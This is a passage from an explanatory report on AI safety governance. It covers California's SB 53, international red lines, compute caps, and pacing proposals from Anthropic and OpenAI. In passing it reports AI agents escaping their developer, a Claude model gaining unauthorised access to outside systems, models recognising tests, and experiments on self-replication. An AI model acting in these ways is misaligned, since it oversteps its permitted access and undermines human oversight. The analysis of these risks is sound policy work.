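If lawmakers instead wrote the thresholds themselves, those thresholds would quickly become outdated. Anthropic gave up its sixfold safety buffer within about a year, and OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months. A particular test written into law in 2025 might now give the same result for every leading model. SB 53's main technical number is 10^26 operations, and the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that depend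 on it.

This argument is strong for capability thresholds but much weaker for governance. Requirements to name a senior executive for risk, hire an independent auditor or report an escape within two days won't become obsolete when the next model arrives. Governance is also where companies' frameworks fall furthest short of existing good practice, so lawmakers could demand more there without predicting what models will be able to do.

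SB 53 improves on voluntary promises. Every developer large enough for the law to cover must now have a framework, including any that signed the Seoul commitments but never published one. A company also can't quietly drop a promise from the framework the law requires. These rules make companies more transparent, but they don't ensure that the promises are adequate.

### A plan for state standards

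California may be moving away from self-written rules. In September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on stronger oversight, including some measures from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the recommendations on 18 November. The main one is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

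Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is a sensible way to keep rules from becoming obsolete, because the legislature could set the goals while the organisations updated the tests. Under such a system, a regulator could also have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report on automated research.

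It would make auditors' independence more important. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The expert panel behind the recommendations suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing future work over an unwelcome finding.

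The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, to report more kinds of incident, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The most controversial proposal is an emergency shutdown power, which would let state officials order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed.

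A shutdown power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents were loose in July, and California would have known even less than the company. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a danger and refused to act. Such cases may be rare, but they are also the ones in which a voluntary framework is least likely to help.

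None of these recommendations is binding yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, when they were due to return to Sacramento. Any law they pass in 2027 will need the signature of Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### Could Washington override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, and the Trump administration has been trying to bring that about. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy*, the president ordered officials in December 2025 to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the White House followed with a policy framework in March 2026. The California Governor's Office warned in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the December order threatened state laws on frontier models and child safety.

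But an executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a court, an agency with the legal authority or, most securely, Congress. Congress rejected an earlier proposal to ban state regulation of AI. When a similar provision was proposed for the annual defence bill, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* from the California Attorney General's Office.

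One reasonable argument for a single national rule is that developers already face different reporting deadlines and penalties in different states. Another is that the risks cross state borders. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditor laws, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. California has also prepared for federal rules. Under SB 53, the state can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal requirements that are at least as strict.

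The dispute is mainly about what would replace the state laws. If Congress set a national minimum and let states add to it, California could keep most of its current rules and go ahead with its new plans. If Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, the United States would again rely on voluntary frameworks. A national copy of SB 53 would extend that law's transparency rules to the whole country, but if it also overrode stricter state laws, it would end Illinois's audits before they began and block California's proposed shutdown power.

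In September, Jefferson Public Radio judged federal regulation unlikely because President Trump was committed to developing AI faster to compete with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a federal law, and the largest developers have signed a nonbinding White House agreement. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will therefore have several state laws to override or build on, but no federal equivalent.

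## International red lines for AI

California can fine OpenAI, and Congress could regulate every American developer, but neither can stop a company abroad from building a dangerous model. Supporters of international red lines want every country to rule out the same few uses and behaviours of AI. The best-known campaign, launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December of that year.

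### Where the lines came from

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five red lines. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, among the signatories. The table shortens the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds the judgement each would require.

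| Subject | No AI system should... | What people would have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | What counts as approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence "unduly" | How much is undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
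| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about whether it can or will cross the other lines | How often is consistently |

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and a country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules strict enough. Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI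 Red Lines*, a post by the research group FAR.AI.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of a red line that both countries' leaders have accepted. It was easy to accept because neither military was eager to hand over the launch decision to AI, and neither had to open its command systems to the other's inspectors. The agreement leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach the person who decides.

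The campaign for a wider agreement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. By July 2026 the campaign's site, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, listed more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, are among the supporters who work at companies the red lines would bind. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed under its new name, Z.ai, although in December 2025 it still had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

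The signatories asked for clear and verifiable red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, because it wants scientists and diplomats to negotiate the definitions. It said that success by the deadline could mean a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or an announcement by a group of willing countries that they were starting work on a treaty. Binding rules would still have to be negotiated after either step.

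### Why draw a line at all?

Unlike the companies' graded thresholds, a red line does not require anyone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This matters more between countries than within one, because a government that distrusts a rival will not trust that rival to judge its own safeguards.

The campaign also argues that red lines are the part of AI policy on which even rivals can agree. Neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist to build a pandemic virus, even though they may never agree on free speech or open models. The Cold War offers some support for this argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, while the superpowers had thousands of missiles aimed at each other.

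A third advantage is stigma. Once most of the world has condemned an activity, a government that pursues it has to hide the work, and scientists may refuse to take part. The campaign cites the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning. The declaration is not binding, but reproductive cloning remains taboo almost everywhere.

These precedents support red lines for AI less than they seem to. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The contrast suggests that stigma needs to be backed by verification when a government badly wants what is banned. Few governments ever wanted to clone people, but a model that can find software flaws or speed up research is very useful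 to any company or army that has one.

The campaign's other precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle-sized countries negotiated without the largest military powers. That could work for landmines because each country that joined laid fewer of them. It would work less well for AI, because a model built in a country that hadn't joined could still harm everyone in the countries that had, and most frontier models come from the United States and China.

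### What can go wrong with a line

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from red lines on harmful behaviour by AI systems. The ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is a red line on use. A government knows whether it has given a computer launch authority, whereas a developer may not know what its model can do.

Many lines on behaviour are also too loosely worded to test. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the same complaint about company thresholds and quotes a British government standard that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been met. Four of the five Beijing lines fail this standard because they depend on words such as "unduly" and "substantially", so an American and a Chinese inspector could disagree in good faith about the same test results.

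Nobody is required to apply the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which leading scientists drew in 2024. It forbids the ability to cause serious financial losses this way, however good the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The model could presumably cause losses on that scale, so on a literal reading it crossed the line. OpenAI released it two days later with restrictions. The release may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was managing an ability that the scientists had wanted to rule out.

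Developers may also not find out that a model would cross a red line on behaviour until it has done so. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Violations can also go unnoticed for months. The World Economic Forum lists breaking into computer systems as an example of a red line. A Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

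Supporters of red lines can reply that people also discover murders after the fact, and the law against murder is still worth having. This argument works for harms that society can survive and punish, but if a model has escaped human control, there may be nobody left who can enforce the penalty.

### Have models crossed the self-replication line?

Researchers disagree about whether AI models have crossed the line on self-replication, even though it should be the easiest line to check, since it depends on whether a system can copy itself and not on a word like "substantially". The disagreement began in December 2024, when a team at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two models had crossed it. Each model, running as an agent on a computer, had produced a separate working copy of itself in at least half of the trials.

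Sceptics think the test left out the difficult parts. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them access to their own weights. A model trying to spread on its own would have to do much more than copy files from one folder to another. It would have to get its weights past a company's security, find or pay for powerful computers, and keep running while people tried to shut it down.

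Britain's AI Security Institute later tested such component skills separately. In its controlled tests, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But a model needs all the skills together to replicate. Suppose replication takes four independent steps, with the same chance of success at each. At 5% per step, a model would succeed about six times in a million (0.05^4). At 60%, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6^4). These results depend heavily on the invented number of steps, and a real model could retry a failed step or meet defenders that the tests left out. Still, the calculation shows how one side can cite the test results as evidence that most attempts would fail, while the other cites the same results as evidence that the chance of success has gone from negligible to serious.

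People also disagree about what the line forbids. The Beijing statement refers to a system that is "able to" copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan models had a kind of approval, since the researchers had asked them to copy themselves. People who read the line as a ban on unauthorised copying will therefore say that the models did not cross it, while those who read it as a ban on the ability will answer that a model which can copy itself when asked could also do so unasked.

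The second reading is closer to the text, and on that reading the Fudan result at least partly crossed the red line. But the tests do not show that any model could survive for long outside its developer's control, which is the danger that motivated the line. Outsiders also can't see all the evidence. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

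Negotiators could write a more precise line, such as a ban on any model running for more than an hour on a computer that its developer had not authorised. Inspectors from rival countries could probably agree on whether that had happened, but by then the model would already be outside its developer's control. A line that takes effect earlier has to rely on tests of the individual skills a model would need to do this, which would reopen the argument about what those tests mean.

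### Counting chips

One way around this problem is to limit something that inspectors can measure. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

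The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. This severe limit is a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to apply. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow.

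The coalition would enforce the limit in three stages:

1. Find the existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them.
3. Keep every large group of chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors can check whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

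Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might take over some of the inspection. Outside the monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows why a threshold of only sixteen H100 chips might be enough. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and training typically uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen chips would therefore perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, passing the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week but needing two years to reach 10^24. A cheater who linked a hundred such groups could in principle reach 10^24 in a week, but would have to hide $50 million worth of chips and the electricity they use.

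The system would therefore be good at detecting large secret data centres and poor at detecting small projects. That is acceptable as long as small projects are harmless, which is where gains in efficiency become a problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *n* years, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take

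10^24 / 3^n

After two years, the 16 hidden chips could complete the same training run in about 80 days, down from two years. After a little over four years, the run would need only about a hundredth as many operations (3^4.2 ≈ 100), or 10^22, and nobody would need permission for it. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable.

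Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. For these reasons the agreement would also ban research into more efficient general-purpose AI. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't count ideas. They would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, though the proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. (Some people would rather limit a measure of the finished model, such as its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text, because better algorithms can't get round a limit on the result.)

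The plan has other weaknesses that its designers acknowledge. Monitoring detects secret violations, but a country that openly left the agreement would still have its chips and could start training at once. The coalition could respond only with pressure, sanctions and, if those failed, unspecified stronger measures. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and a system that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government.

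Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research, because even if nobody trained another, it could find efficiency gains that undermine the limits. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that AI had dramatically accelerated the company's research. Its models still can't do the most important work alone, so it may not be too late. But an agreement signed now would probably also have to control how companies use the models they already have.

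A limit on computation can't replace the Beijing lines, because checking compliance can show that nobody is training a very large model, but not that an existing model won't deceive its designers or help with a weapon. The limit's advantage is that two hostile governments could agree on whether somebody had broken it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on how companies develop and release frontier models can also be verified and independently audited. No government has yet tried a system on this scale.

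### China's yellow and red lines

Any such agreement would need China's participation, and Chinese institutions have been developing their own rules. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for Chinese developers that sets yellow lines and red lines. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

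The yellow lines work like the alert thresholds in Western frameworks. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but like other red lines, they are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues describe one biological red line as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Even a good search engine lowers those barriers a little, and the wording doesn't specify how much is too much. The framework does name specific benchmarks for testing this, so developers at least know where to begin.

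Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five others joined an updated version the following July. They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. These commitments are voluntary, as are the Shanghai framework and the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, which recognises weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as dangers.

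China's binding AI rules mostly address issues other than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, developers have had to register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, but the assessment covers matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and require developers to maintain frontier safety policies. That would probably be a smaller change for China than for the United States, which has no comparable mandatory check before release.

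The overlap between Chinese and Western frameworks is encouraging because negotiators would not first have to persuade each other that the dangers exist. But China's frameworks are at least as hard to check from abroad as American ones.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The signs from US-China relations were mixed. Brookings was pessimistic in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But by mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

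After that meeting, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which it named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits anyone to a red line. The channel could still be valuable, because if a model escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing would need to learn quickly that no person had ordered the attack.

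The largest new declaration, the Paris Call, came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, most of them by video. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The American Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Britain and Japan also joined the meeting but were not among the signatories.

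The signatories agreed on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed on a better system for sharing warnings about serious incidents, particularly cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Finally, they agreed that developers should disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation and build ways to shut a model down. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory.

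The Paris Call comes closest to a red line in its signatories' promise to build shutdown mechanisms, but they did not promise to abandon a model if those mechanisms failed. By contrast, one of the Global Call's examples would prohibit developing any system that people can't immediately terminate once they have lost control of it. The Paris declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call is too weak.

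That is fair, but a later agreement would also need common tests and incident reports. Rivals can't enforce a line on cyberattacks or self-replication until they measure those abilities in the same way. The more serious shortcoming is that the Paris Call includes two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments that could compel the other developers.

Talks on autonomous weapons show how long the next stage can take. The Global Call includes a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control among its examples. Diplomats had already discussed the subject for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. On 21 November, a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most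 countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

The Global Call's organisers can point to six workshops in five countries within six months as evidence of progress in persuading people. They say the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and agreeing on which dangers need red lines is much easier than agreeing on where to draw them.

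Three days after the Geneva conference, Guterres urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In effect, that moves the hoped-for date to late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to press for the safeguards. Britain may do so, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when the country chairs the G20 in 2027. Unlike the group that signed in Paris, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

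## Proposals to slow development at shared thresholds

Governments may take years to agree on red lines, and a company that slows down alone in the meantime falls behind its rivals. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways for the main developers to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every developer to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability levels that none of them will pass until people can monitor the models well enough.

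### Why each company waits for the others

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

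An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Companies A and B each choose whether to pace their development or race. In the last column, a rule also requires both to pace. An inspector catches 90% of violators, who then lose 2 points, so the average penalty for racing is 1.8 points.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff without a rule | A's payoff with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
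| Pace | Pace | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Pace | 4 | 2.2 |
| Pace | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0.2 |

Without a rule, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. With the rule, A does better by pacing, whatever B does. But the rule works only if the inspector catches enough violators. If he caught only 40% of them, the average penalty for racing would be 0.8 points, less than the 1 point gained, and both companies would race again.

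The real situation may be more hopeful, because A's leaders may fear a catastrophe enough that racing against a careful rival is worth only 2.5 points to them. In that case, they would pace if they were confident that B would too, and race otherwise. A reliable way to see what B was doing would be enough, without the threat of a penalty. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, describes a similar problem at the company, which makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

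Amodei believes companies can also change the incentives, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, and Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a measurement of its model. But these steps required much less sacrifice than falling months behind competitors would.

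### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

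He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have much more to work with in today's models. He argues that the danger would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment.

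Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" rather than wait for lawmakers to catch up.

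### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law should contain. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives some of the wording behind the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks of their commercial models.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing".
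3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would work inside each company.
4. **Speed limits.** Developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle would impose on every developer roughly the duty that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February. Anthropic dropped it partly because its rivals weren't bound by it. The principle doesn't solve the hardest part of the old policy, which is choosing the thresholds and deciding when safety has improved enough.

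Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi agrees on both points but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He writes that major companies already test their models and that a company determined to game a mandatory risk report probably could.

Embedded evaluators, who correspond to the inspector in the payoff table, are meant to address that weakness. Amodei's September essay compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have continuing access similar to an employee's, check whether a company follows its stated practices, and report incidents. They would also help assess how the company trains its models, so they could see a problem before a model was finished and ready to test.

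Anthropic committed to this step in September and has since started working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect. That reason is understandable, but the information a company most wants to hide from competitors may also be what an evaluator needs to measure how fast the company is progressing.

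### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model and keep the cycle of models building models from accelerating out of control.

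Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and can't do anything useful during the wait. The table shows the effect each waiting period would have.

| Wait | Time per generation | Increase | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | About 26 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | About 6 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | About 4 |

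The last column supports the comparison with a control rod. If automation cut the work on each generation from 120 days to 10, a company could produce 36 generations a year without a waiting period, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows development most when development is most dangerous, without anyone having to predict when that will be.

A 90-day wait would still leave development faster than it used to be. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If that meant the time per model generation had fallen from 240 days to 120, the wait would raise it to 210.

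In practice the rule would delay a company's progress by less than the full waiting period, because the company could prepare data, design experiments and keep using its previous model in the meantime. The better the new model is at research compared with the old one, the more the rule would slow the company, but the more the company would also gain by breaking it.

A law would also have to define when training ends, since a company could otherwise use a nearly finished model for research and start the clock later. The law would also need to define what counts as a new model, or a company might release ten small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier.

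### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. For that period, staff can't use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable, but they can use it for work on alignment, security and other safety problems. The exemption makes sense because a slowdown is supposed to help safety research catch up, but the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

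Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests the company used the time.

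Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker reports that the releases are on hold until the company gets better at flagging misuse.

These steps go further than Anthropic's current safety policy requires, but the company hasn't promised to repeat them. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told prospective investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

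### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable a model can become before certain safeguards exist, but would not slow development below that limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

The measure he prefers, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. If *L* is the average loss over a test text, then

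perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7, and a loss of 1.8 gives about 6.0. A model with a perplexity of 6 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI published the average loss, also called log-perplexity, of several of its models on its internal codebase. The table converts these figures into perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

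| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. He is especially worried that AI will find ways to improve pretraining. OpenAI's models suddenly began solving open mathematical problems, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doesn't expect safety research to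 keep pace if that happens.

Limits based on perplexity have two advantages. Developers can't get around them by using better algorithms, as they can with limits on computing power. Developers can also track perplexity during training, so they could stop when a model reached the limit. With most capability tests, they learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

But nobody knows which values on this scale are dangerous. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular values. A limit of 0.70 might therefore be far too cautious or already too late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set an initial limit or a date.

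### What perplexity misses

Companies can't directly compare their scores, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 250. The first divides it into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is about 2.7. The second divides it into 200 tokens, so its average loss is 1.25 and its perplexity is about 3.5, which makes it look worse.

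Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would solve this problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might need to do so. They would also need to test on the same text, because code is more predictable than prose. A model that had been trained on that text would score too well. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's test set. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Other rivals may be less willing to share a test based on private code.

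Perplexity also misses much of what developers do after pretraining. Reasoning step by step lets a model solve far harder problems but doesn't lower its perplexity. Zvi points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI made its models much more capable, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would hardly have constrained this progress.

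A company that reached the limit could again stop pretraining and put its computing power into reasoning. Altman and Brockman therefore want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. That is sensible, but it brings back the disputes over capability tests that relying on a single number was supposed to avoid.

Pachocki also acknowledges that no model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. As models approach that floor, equal reductions in loss will correspond to larger and larger gains in intelligence. Each reduction would then be more dangerous than the last, so successive limits would have to be closer together.

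Even so, perplexity could be useful before companies can compare their figures. A sudden drop between two generations of a company's models would be a warning that progress was accelerating. Zvi wants Anthropic to publish its figures for this reason, though he thinks securities law may prevent that until 14 December, when the quiet period after its flotation ends.

### Proof that people can still monitor the models

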